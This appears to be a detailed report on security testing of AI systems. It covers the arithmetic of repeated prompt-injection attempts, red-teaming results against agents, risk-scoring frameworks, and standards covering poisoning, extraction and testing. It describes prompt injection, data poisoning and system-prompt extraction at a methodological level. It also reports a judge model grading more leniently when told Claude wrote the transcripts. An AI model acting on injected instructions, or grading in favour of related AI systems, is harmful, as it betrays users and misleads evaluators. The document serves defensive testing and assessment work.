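The choice of judge can also bias the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. A laboratory that used such a model to judge its own products might therefore report slightly inflated results. For its browser tests, Anthropic used a program in each simulated environment to check whether the injection had worked.

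### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

As the spam filter showed, a 1% chance per attempt soon adds up. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt and almost 100% by the 200th. CAISI's increase from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts is also far smaller than the formula predicts.

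The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose a tester tries ten scenarios, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success in one of them and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak one and nowhere else, so the average rises to only about 10%. If every scenario had a 1% chance per attempt, it would rise to about 63%. Both cases start from the same 1% average, so a tester can only tell them apart by reporting each scenario separately.

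Like the spammer, a program such as Shade also learns from each failure, which the formula ignores.

A test in which every attack fails still leaves some uncertainty. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

For 300 attempts without a success, the bound is just under 1%. The same calculation applies to the judge in the previous example. If people check its verdicts on 300 failed attacks and find no mistakes, its false alarm rate could still be almost 1%, which was enough to triple the strong model's reported rate.

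The programmer Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, which would still allow about five successes in 10,000 emails. This bound holds only if the 6,000 attempts were independent and future attacks are drawn at random from the same mix of attacks. It sets no limit on how often an attack based on a new idea would work.

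Anthropic's browser tests show how much depends on these conditions. None of ten attempts in each of 110 environments succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.27%. But attempts in the same environment have a lot in common, and counting only the 110 environments raises the bound to 2.7%. Neither bound applies to an attacker who studies the safeguards, because the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7.

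The same caution applies to the coding tests with the stronger Shade. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.1%. However, the filters had already sent the most suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so the rest may have been easier to resist.

### What these tests can establish

Defenders of this kind of testing can reply that it can be useful without proving a system secure. Buyers often have to choose between products, and large differences between models seem to be real. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same throughout the 2025 competition, and mostly held when Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the models "differed sharply" and that capability was not a consistent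 guide to how well they resisted attacks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi, a difference buyers could not have learned from ordinary benchmarks.

Small differences are much less reliable, because the stronger version of Shade changed the ranking of Anthropic's models. A ranking is most useful when it comes with the date, the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use.

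Testing also finds faults that developers can fix. By testing Fable 5.1 together with its filters, Anthropic learned that diverting requests to an older model could make the product easier to attack, and it is now working on how the filters interact. It also found that the safeguards reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the browser tests from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. Gray Swan's three-week public bug bounty goes further by paying people to attack agents as companies deploy them, rather than in a simulation.

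These methods cannot certify that an agent will withstand the next attack. Updating the tests helps, but no one can list every attack. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) catalogue 40 attack techniques and 112 variants in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, but they left out specific procedures, which they judged too numerous and too quick to change to be worth listing.

Willison thinks laboratories have made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying systems where it could cause irreversible damage. Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to take. Testers can use ordinary software tests to check such limits, for example whether the email assistant has permission to send messages.

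## How a test result becomes a risk estimate

Suppose testers send an email assistant 10,000 hostile messages, and ten of them make it forward a confidential contract. The success rate is 0.1%. To decide whether to deploy the assistant, a manager also needs to know how many people will attack it, what a leaked contract would cost and how much loss the company will accept. Risk frameworks are procedures for adding this information to the test result.

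### What a risk assessment adds

In this example the assets, or things worth protecting, include the contracts, customers' personal data and the mailbox itself.

Likelihood usually means the chance that harm occurs within some period, such as a year, so it depends on the number of attempts as well as on the test result. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 0.1% gives these results:

| Hostile emails in a year | Chance of at least one leak |
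|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

The test result is the same in every row.

The impact of a leak depends on what the contract contains and who obtains it, and the company's lawyers probably know more about that than the testers. The company then chooses a treatment. It could stop the assistant from forwarding attachments, require a person to approve each message, buy insurance or leave things as they are. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and someone with the authority has to accept or reject it.

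*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a test result can enter that last decision at the US Department of Defense. Developers claim, for instance, that a system will do its job without introducing unacceptable risks, and they support the claim with evidence such as test reports. The system counts as "assured" only once the relevant stakeholders accept the argument, and they also decide how much risk is acceptable.

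They also warn against assessing each kind of risk separately. A security team might check a robot only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks only its mechanical parts. Both could approve a robot that an adversarial example would send into a dangerous manoeuvre.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 23894, the guide that ISO/IEC 5338 recommends for AI risks, dates from February 2023. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged in 2024 as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*. The guide follows ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, clause by clause, and in many places just refers the reader to it. An organisation sets its criteria, identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and then monitors and records the results.

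Some of the advice is specific to AI, such as keeping an inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI and expecting historical information to be limited. But the clause on risk analysis, where a test result would have to become an estimate, is only about a page long. The guide also has little about attackers. According to the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), one annex includes security among an organisation's objectives. Another groups the sources of risk under seven headings, such as hardware and level of automation, none of which mentions attacks.

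NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and its risks, "measure" covers analysis and testing, and "manage" covers priorities and treatment. The result of testing the email assistant belongs under "measure", and the decision to deploy it belongs under "manage".

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) compares eight existing approaches, including NIST's. It classifies the output of NIST's approach as guidance and rates the approach's dependence on the assessor's judgement as high. This seems fair, because although both documents can stop a company from forgetting a step, two competent teams could follow the same one and reach very different estimates for the same assistant.

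### The risk matrix

In 2021, Microsoft introduced a risk assessment specifically for AI security. Huang and colleagues reviewed a 2024 version and described its scoring matrices as semi-quantitative, with results that often depend on the assessor's interpretation.

A risk matrix sorts likelihood and impact into bands and gives each combination a rating. The one below is an invented example.

| Likelihood in a year | Loss under €100,000 | Loss of €100,000 to €1 million | Loss over €1 million |
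|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Take two risks from the middle cell. One has a likelihood of 11% and a loss of €110,000, so the expected loss is

0.11 × €110,000 = €12,100.

The other has a likelihood of 49% and a loss of €900,000:

0.49 × €900,000 = €441,000.

The second expected loss is about 36 times the first, but both risks are "medium". A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. This one rates a 9% chance of losing €900,000 as "low", although the expected loss of €81,000 is nearly seven times that of the first risk.

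A small change in the inputs can also change a rating that is near a boundary. With 100 hostile emails a year, the chance of a leak from the email assistant is 9.5%, and with 110 it is 10.4%. If a leak would cost €500,000, those ten extra emails change the rating from low to medium.

A company that uses a matrix loses nothing by recording its estimates next to the rating, and they would show that the two "medium" risks call for very different budgets. People usually defend matrices on the grounds that the inputs are rough. If a company can't tell whether to expect 50 attacks or 5,000, an expected loss to the nearest hundred euros would be false precision, and a matrix at least gets managers to discuss the worst risks.

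### Severity scores for agents

Security teams already rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. OWASP has adapted it for AI agents. It released version 0.8 of the result, called AIVSS, in March 2026, as Ken Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is

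score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M.

B is the flaw's CVSS score. F is the sum of ten ratings for characteristics that make an agent more dangerous, such as acting without approval, using powerful tools or remembering earlier sessions. Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects whether an exploit is known, and M reflects how well the defences work.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gives malicious instructions to a public agent that has access to a company's internal code tools. B is 9.4, F is 9, T is 0.97 and M is 1, so the score is

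9.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 9.9.

The agent's characteristics add little here because the flaw's score was already near the maximum. They matter more for minor flaws. With F at 6.5, a CVSS score of 2.1 rises to 7.1, which is "high". In such cases OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw.

A security test affects the score mainly through M, which is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Defences count as strong only if someone has validated them and they hold under real operating conditions. In the example, strong defences would reduce the score from 9.9 ("critical") to 6.6 ("medium"). A flaw behind strong defences can score at most 6.7, which is too low for a "high" rating.

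The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor judges a defence to be strong, and OWASP doesn't specify how rarely attacks must succeed for it to qualify. An assessor who had seen only the earlier Shade results for Claude Opus 5, where 2.68% of attempts succeeded, might have chosen 0.67. The stronger Shade's 90.93% success rate would suggest 1. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to calibrate it against experience.

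The score is also a poor substitute for likelihood. T is 0.5 if no exploit is known, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated one and 1 if attackers are using it. The minor flaw above would score 4.7, 7.1 and 7.2, so once an exploit has been demonstrated, its use in actual attacks adds only 0.1. OWASP's reason is that a prompt injection is just text, so anyone can reuse one that has been demonstrated. That explains who is able to attack, but a company with limited staff also needs to know which flaws criminals are currently exploiting.

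OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because the scores only rank flaws. Even for ordinary software, the evidence behind scoring formulas is limited. NIST (2022) evaluated the CVSS version 3 equation by how well it captured the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. That test can't show whether flaws with higher scores cause larger losses.

### Rules tied to MITRE ATLAS

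Huang and colleagues try to make assessments repeatable. Their framework uses MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which links attack techniques to mitigations. An assessor looks in specified files for evidence of 62 controls, such as access control or query limits, and scores each from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules then give every technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 means easiest to carry out.

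The rules first work out the strength of each mitigation. Where a mitigation needs several controls, the weakest one sets its strength. Where controls can replace each other, the strongest one counts. The feasibility level then depends on which mitigations are "core" for the technique and which are optional. For model extraction, the paper suggests access control and query limits as core and monitoring as optional. With invented scores, the rules give these levels:

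| Access control | Query limits | Monitoring | Feasibility of extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If any core mitigation is missing, feasibility is 3 however strong the others are.

The researchers then verified the rules formally. They used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for scores that would make the rules misbehave. They checked four properties:

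- Every mitigation strength and feasibility level stays between 0 and 3.
- Every possible combination of scores produces a level.
- The rules apply in the stated order, starting with the highest level.
- Raising a control's score never raises feasibility.

The solver ran 302 checks across 32 mitigations and 54 techniques and found no counterexample. This amounts to a proof because the checks cover every possible combination of scores. The last property is the most useful in practice because it prevents a company from improving its rating by weakening a defence.

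But the proof covers only what happens after the assessor has entered the scores. When a second assessor scored 15 controls on each of two projects, the two agreed exactly in 60% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. That may be too optimistic, because 7 of the 12 disagreements were over whether a control was present or absent. On KServe, a tool for running models, one assessor gave query limits a 1 and the other a 0. In the table above, that difference alone moves extraction from level 2 to level 3.

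The evidence can also be weak. For access control, the assessor consults a project's README file, security policy and documentation, so a well-described control that fails under attack could still score well. The control for red teaming of language models scores 0 if no red teaming is done, 1 if it is informal, 2 if it is structured and 3 if it is routine and automated, so a model that failed every test could still get a 3.

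Huang and colleagues evaluated the framework on five open-source projects, using the 15 controls they could check in public files. They recalculated the levels as if eight of those controls had top scores. For vLLM, a program that runs language models, the number of techniques at level 0 rose from zero to nine, but 25 stayed at level 3. They also actually added an automatically generated list of software components and automated code scanning to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each copy, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0.

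These results show that the ratings change when controls improve. The researchers ran no attacks, so the results don't show that a technique at level 3 is easier to carry out than one at level 1. They also gave every technique the same impact. The ratings depend on the choice of rules as well. When the researchers treated all controls as irreplaceable, every technique in every project stayed at level 3, even after the improvements.

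This lets an auditor trace each rating back to a file and repeat the calculation. The paper distinguishes feasibility from likelihood. The table compares what each method offers in place of likelihood and where a test result would enter the method.

| Method | What it offers on likelihood | Where a test result enters |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | A process for the organisation's own analysis | Risk analysis |
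| NIST framework | Guidance for the organisation's own analysis | The "measure" function |
| Microsoft | A rating in a matrix | The assessor's ratings |
| OWASP | Whether an exploit is known or in use | The factor for defences |
| Huang and colleagues | Feasibility from 0 to 3 | Only as evidence that testing takes place |

### Can anyone estimate the likelihood of an attack?

There is a serious argument that nobody can turn a test result into a risk estimate. Past attack frequencies predict future ones only if the underlying process is stable, and it isn't, because attackers adapt. The records of AI attacks are also too sparse to give a frequency. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers severity and likelihood.

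The point about stability is a strong objection to methods borrowed from engineering. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* argues that techniques such as fault tree analysis, which assume random failures, do not suit AI systems. In a fault tree, an engineer multiplies the probabilities of independent failures. If a filter misses 1% of hostile emails and the model follows the instructions in 1% of those it reads, the combined probability is 0.01%. But an attacker looks for an email that defeats both, and such an email could succeed close to 100% of the time.

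However, a likelihood can be an informed judgement about a short period rather than a long-run frequency, and the company can revise it as it learns more. When test results are unstable, these estimates go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark more than doubled between July and September 2026 as the set of attacks changed, so a yearly review would probably be too slow.

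Attackers who adapt can succeed far more often than a test suggests, as when CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. But adapting takes time and skill, and many attackers want a profit. Suppose a stolen contract is worth €2,000 to a criminal. At a success rate of 0.1%, each email brings in €2 on average, so an automated campaign at one cent per email is very profitable. If a new defence makes every attempt take an hour of skilled work worth €50, even a 1% success rate brings in only €20 per attempt on average, and the criminal loses money.

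This reasoning suggests which attackers to expect, but it doesn't produce a probability. It fails for spies and others who don't need a profit, and automated attackers such as Shade may remove the need for the hour of skilled work. Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024) have proposed a risk analysis framework for attacks on systems with AI components, using automated driving as their example, so at least some researchers consider the problem tractable.

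The premise that records are thin is the hardest to dispute. The case studies in the UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* include theoretical proofs of concept as well as real attacks, and a demonstration by researchers can't be used to estimate how often criminals do the same. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (2026) uses news reports as evidence and notes that people disagree about what counts as AI. News reports also omit attacks that nobody noticed and most of those that failed, so they can't be used to count attempts or calculate a success rate.

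Defenders of likelihood estimates reply that conventional security copes with the same problem. Companies rarely have complete records of attacks on ordinary software, so they look at exposure (who can reach the system), the resources an attack would require and which flaws attackers are already exploiting. One public model, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software flaw within 30 days.

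Exposure and cost carry over well to AI. An assistant that reads mail from strangers is more exposed than one that reads only colleagues' messages, and the company can get a minimum count of hostile emails from its mail logs. Observed exploitation carries over less well. A flaw in one version of a program is the same for everyone who runs that version, so an attack on one company is evidence that the others are at risk. Prompt injection depends on an assistant's instructions, tools and permissions, so an attack on one assistant is weaker evidence about another.

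A company therefore can't calculate a precise probability, but it can often decide without one. Suppose each leak costs €200,000, the success rate is 0.1% and the company expects between 10 and 1,000 hostile emails a year. The expected loss is then between €2,000 and €200,000 a year. If removing a permission would prevent the leaks for €1,000 a year, it is worthwhile anywhere in that range. A redesign costing €50,000 a year would be worthwhile only above 250 hostile emails a year, so the company knows it needs a better estimate of how many it will receive. If new attacks could raise the success rate tenfold, it can repeat the calculation with 1%.

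### The draft European standard on AI risk

prEN 18228, the draft European Standard on AI risk management, includes likelihood in its definition of risk. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reports that the drafters finalised a text with a revised scope in December and sent it to the European Commission. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), followed in May 2026. A twelve-week ballot opened on 7 May, according to *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026), a page from the Serbian standards institute, ISS. Germany held its public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

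The draft is for providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must set objective criteria for the risk they will accept, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels. Two makers of road-sign models could therefore set different limits and both meet this requirement.

CEN-CENELEC excludes risks to organisations themselves. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign is within scope, because someone could be hurt. A leaked contract that only costs the company money appears to be out of scope, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 would count that loss. If the same attack exposed customers' medical records, it could affect their right to privacy and so come within scope.

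The draft has no separate clause on security. It covers deliberate acts under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which a note says can be intentional. This includes a user who tries to trick a chatbot. The term fits less well when a stranger sends a hostile email to someone else's assistant, because the stranger isn't obviously using the system. A provider could still treat such an email as a hazard, and the sensible reading is that it should. A separate draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), covers the technical side of security and went to enquiry on the same day.

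A separate clause on testing has sections on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The provider puts the test plan in its risk management file. For the road-sign model, the plan could include an attack with stickers, but the provider would still have to estimate how often people will put such stickers on real signs.

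## What the newer standards require of a security test

Between February 2025 and October 2026, standards bodies published four more documents and one draft relevant to AI security testing. Two of the five, ETSI's EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 (the draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI), would require a company that follows them to test for security. Of the two, only the draft has a section on acceptance criteria, and that section is less than a page long.

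| Document | Sets requirements? | Names attacks or test techniques? | Fixes a threat model? | Gives an acceptance criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI TR 103 910 (February 2025) | No | Test types and methods for machine learning | No | Describes quality criteria, none binding |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (November 2025) | Yes | General software techniques, with additions for data and models | No, the tester identifies the risks | No section on it |
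| ETSI EN 304 223 (December 2025) | Yes | A few attacks, no techniques | No, the company analyses its own threats | No |
| prEN 18282 (draft, May 2026) | Yes, once adopted | Five groups of attack and several types of test | Has a section on what the attacker knows | Has a section of less than a page |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (October 2026) | No | At least a dozen attacks, no clause on testing | No | No |

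### Two duties to test in EN 304 223

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. It builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its 13 principles follow a system through five phases:

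- **Design (1 to 4):** staff awareness, design for security, threats and risks, human responsibility.
- **Development (5 to 9):** assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing.
- **Deployment (10):** communication with users and others.
- **Maintenance (11 and 12):** updates and monitoring.
- **End of life (13):** disposal of data and models.

Each principle contains provisions for particular roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators put it into service and maintain it. One company can be both. Principle 9, on testing and evaluation, has six provisions in ETSI (2025).

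| Provision | Who | What they do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Make sure that everything they release has been through testing as part of a security assessment | shall |
| 5.2.5-2 | System operators | Test before deployment, with the developers' support | shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | should |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Share their findings with operators | should |
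| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | Check that outputs don't let operators or users reverse engineer the model or its training data | should |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | Check that outputs don't give operators or users unintended influence over the system | should |

This goes further than ISO/IEC 5338, which a developer could arguably conform to without ever attacking the model. Having two separate tests also makes sense because the company that trains a language model can't know which tools and permissions a customer will give it, and the customer usually can't examine the model's parameters.

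But the two mandatory provisions do not specify which attacks to try, how many times to try them, or what result is good enough. A developer who tried ten attacks and found that all of them succeeded would still have carried out a test. That result would most clearly breach a provision under principle 2, which requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This closely resembles "the model shall resist adversarial examples", the kind of requirement that ETSI's own guide for drafters warns against. Read literally, the provision would probably exclude every current agent, since participants in the 2025 red-teaming competition succeeded against all 13 models. On a looser reading, almost any developer who had tried to defend a system could claim to meet it.

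Under the text, a failed test need not stop a release. Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must pass this on to users. Operators must also apply controls to the risks they find, but may consider cost and their own tolerance for risk. This is realistic for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to eliminate, but it means that each company decides for itself what test result is acceptable.

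Principle 9 also covers the main attacks unevenly. Provision 5.2.5-4 amounts to an extraction test. Provision 5.2.5-4.1 comes closest to prompt injection, but it concerns influence by operators and users, not by a stranger who hides instructions in an email. ETSI names indirect prompt injection as a risk in its introduction but not in any provision. A developer should still test for it, because ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack includes any specially crafted input that causes "unintended outcomes".

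The standard relies on records to deal with poisoning. ETSI observes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where they got public training data and how they used it, and recommends recording the address and date of each page they copied. Like the records that ISO/IEC 5338 requires, these help developers clean up after poisoning, but keeping them is not a test for backdoors in the model.

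Other provisions cover repeated testing. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so a company can't simply rely on a supplier's published score. A new setting requires reviewing the threats again. That would have been relevant to Gray Swan's coding tests, where a changed default let models reason before answering. Developers "should" test security again after a major update, but this is only a recommendation, and the standard doesn't define "major".

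### Where the NIST and OWASP guides come in

ETSI lists publications that may help before most of its principles. For testing, these include OWASP's AI Exchange (the security guide that van der Veer founded) and material from ENISA, Google and others. NIST's taxonomy of attacks is listed under threats and risks instead. Nobody has to use any of these publications to conform.

ETSI cites the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, and under its rules only that edition applies. ETSI's reference to OWASP's guide has no date, so the latest version applies. A tester who follows both references could therefore be using a current list of threats with a three-year-old taxonomy.

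More recent work from both organisations, such as CAISI's evaluation of agents and OWASP's scoring system for them, would help with questions that EN 304 223 leaves open. Neither organisation sets a pass mark, and the ETSI standard doesn't require companies to use either approach.

### ISO/IEC 27090 as a list of things to test

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 in October 2026. ISO describes it as guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating security threats specific to AI. The standard covers at least a dozen such threats, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent description of it. They include data and model poisoning, evasion (which covers adversarial examples), model theft, prompt injection and membership inference. The standard spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it.

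The standard draws on ISO/IEC 5338, and an annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they threaten. It therefore supplies part of the security supplement that ISO/IEC 5338 lacks. A developer following the older standard's data engineering process could use the annex to see which attacks matter at that stage.

None of its main clauses is about testing. "Detecting" an attack mostly means noticing it while it is happening or about to happen, whereas a tester looks for the weakness before anyone exploits it. Testing can include trying to get past a detector, but a page about poisoning that covers the attack, its consequences and its mitigations is unlikely to have room for a test procedure that two laboratories could repeat.

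The catalogue may be most useful for setting the scope of a test. A buyer could require a laboratory to try at least one attack of each relevant kind and to explain any omissions. This would prevent a supplier from testing only small changes to images and calling the result a security test. The buyer would have to add some risks, since ISO27001security notes that the standard largely disregards accidents and insiders. For a carmaker, insiders would include its own data scientists but not a labelling firm's employee who sabotages road-sign data.

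### Adapting ordinary software testing

Software testers already have an international method in the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 explains how to apply it to AI. The committees for software engineering and for AI wrote this 34-page technical specification together, and ISO and IEC published it on 3 November 2025. Its introduction, in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), describes what each older document contributes:

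- 29119-1 explains the concepts.
- 29119-2 defines test processes at three levels: the whole organisation, the management of a set of tests, and the running of the tests themselves.
- 29119-3 covers the records that testers keep.
- 29119-4 describes techniques for designing tests.
- ISO/IEC 20246 covers reviews, in which people examine a document or other piece of work.

Only 29119-2 and 29119-3 are normative references, which means their content can form part of the requirements. The specification's strictest requirements therefore cover how testers organise and record their work. This has some value for security, because a reader of a well-kept test record can see that a laboratory stopped after ten attempts, even if no rule required more.

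The specification starts from risks. The tester identifies what could go wrong, then selects suitable practices and techniques. With the road-sign model, the list might begin like this:

| Risk | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The supplier labelled some signs wrongly | A test of data quality |
| Stickers make the model misread a sign | A test of the model |
| The software crops the sign out of the camera image | An integration test |
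| The car brakes too late after reading the sign | A test of the whole system |

ETSI's TR 104 066 leaves out the last two rows. It also leaves out static tests (which examine something without running it) for systems built from experts' rules. TS 42119-2 has a section on these tests.

Security is much less prominent. The contents list has sections on specialist tests for data quality and models, but no heading on attacks or adversarial testing. A tester could treat security as one of the common test types and look for robustness among the model tests. The clause on identifying risks is only about a page long, and an annex gives an example of a risk assessment. If nobody identifies stickers as a risk, the tester has no reason to choose a test that would reveal the problem.

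"Ground truth" is defined as the value that a label gives for an item of data, which, according to a note to the definition, may not match the real world. Suppose a saboteur at the labelling firm marks stop signs with stickers on them as speed limits, and the developer gets both the training and test data from that firm. The poisoned model then calls each stickered stop sign a speed limit, the test marks these answers as correct, and the measured accuracy is high. To find the error, a data quality test has to compare some labels with the photographs themselves.

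Other parts of the series deal more directly with attackers. The introduction describes Part 7 as red teaming guidance that doesn't depend on a particular technology, so it could help a team plan its work and report the results but is unlikely to describe specific attacks in detail. Part 8 covers assessing generative AI that turns text prompts into text, and includes requirements. It should suit a chatbot better than an agent, whose most harmful output may be a tool call. Part 3 covers verification and validation.

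### Risk-based testing in TR 103 910

ETSI's other report on AI testing, TR 103 910, comes from its committee on testing methods, not the one on AI security. Fraunhofer FOKUS developed it with the University of Göttingen and the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. According to the standards list in *certification and evaluation*, from the KIOS research centre at the University of Cyprus, TR 103 910 covers models that learn from labelled examples, from unlabelled data, or by trial and reward. It also describes how to fit testing into the life cycle, which TR 104 066 hardly addresses.

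Risk-based testing, which the report recommends, can be reduced to a simple calculation. Suppose a carmaker has 100 hours for testing and estimates these annual losses:

| Failure | Likelihood | Harm | Expected loss | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads signs in fog | 30% | €2 million | €600,000 | 60 |
| Misreads signs with stickers | 3% | €10 million | €300,000 | 30 |
| Misreads rotated signs | 5% | €2 million | €100,000 | 10 |

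Dividing the 100 hours among the failures in proportion to their expected losses is crude, but it is better than spending them all on whichever test is easiest to run.

The method works better for fog than for attackers, because attackers respond to what the carmaker does. If the carmaker fixes the problem with stickers, a saboteur may start rotating signs, and the 5% will no longer be right. The carmaker should therefore recalculate after each fix and keep some hours for testers who ignore the list. Those testers also have the best chance of finding an attack that nobody had thought to include.

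### From circumstances to measures in prEN 18282

Of the five, the draft European standard prEN 18282 covers security testing in the most detail. It supports Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, on cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but can also apply to other AI systems. It covers only AI-specific security, so a provider still has to protect its servers and networks under other standards.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the full text at €149.80 and up, and the free sample in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) ends partway through the definitions. Without buying the text, readers can see the scope, principles and contents list, but not the wording of the requirements in clauses 5 to 12. The headings show which steps a provider has to take, but not how demanding each step is.

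The provider starts with the relevant circumstances: the system's purpose and context, its assets, and the conditions in which it operates. The draft distinguishes short-term "circumstances" from the structural "environment". For the road-sign model, roadworks with temporary signs would be a circumstance, and the car's map and other sensors would be part of the environment. A normative annex covers AI-specific assets.

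The next clause covers vulnerabilities and the one after it covers threats. Each has a section linking vulnerabilities, threats and the measures against them. A model flaw is a weakness in the model's design or implementation that an attacker can exploit. An operational vulnerability lies in how someone has configured or uses the system, according to the sample of definitions in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. For example, an email assistant that follows instructions in messages has a model flaw. If its owner has also let it send contracts to strangers, that is an operational vulnerability, which is much easier to fix.

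The provider then determines which risks are relevant and whether to accept them. The results can feed into the provider's overall risk management, the subject of prEN 18228. However, a note in prEN 18282 says that cybersecurity risk can include harm to an organisation, which prEN 18228 leaves out. A provider using both drafts would probably need to mark which risks belong in which file.

The clause on measures is the longest, at about 12 pages. It deals with five groups of threat: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each there are five kinds of measure. Against poisoned road-sign data, a provider might use the following:

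- **Prevent:** buy labels only from suppliers it has checked.
- **Detect:** compare a sample of labels with the photographs.
- **Respond:** stop using the affected model.
- **Resolve:** remove the bad data and retrain.
- **Control:** limit the damage, for instance by making the car check its map before it obeys a sign.

The draft uses the word "control" more narrowly than most security writing, which applies it to all five categories. A company that copies its existing list of controls into the last category would misread the draft.

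A final section covers generative AI, including language models. It takes up about a page at most.

### The testing clause of prEN 18282

Clause 11 sets out the testing requirements in about three pages. It begins with general requirements and with "life cycle triggers", presumably the events after which a provider must test. It then covers several types of test, including two that TR 104 066 lacks.

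One is poisoning resistance testing, a heading that suggests an experiment in which testers poison a copy of the training data. They might add 100 images of stop signs with stickers on them, all falsely labelled, then run the provider's usual checks and train a model on the remaining data. If the checks remove 97 of the 100 and the model still reads stickered signs correctly, the provider has some evidence that its measures work. But the experiment covers only the poison the testers chose, and a saboteur who knows the checks would choose something else.

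The other is confidentiality testing. The draft defines confidentiality attacks to include reconstructing training data, finding out whether a record was in it, copying the model, and extracting the system prompt. These attacks need different tests. A tester could measure model copying by training a substitute on the system's answers to 10,000 queries and reporting how often the two agree. For the system prompt, one successful extraction may be enough for the system to fail.

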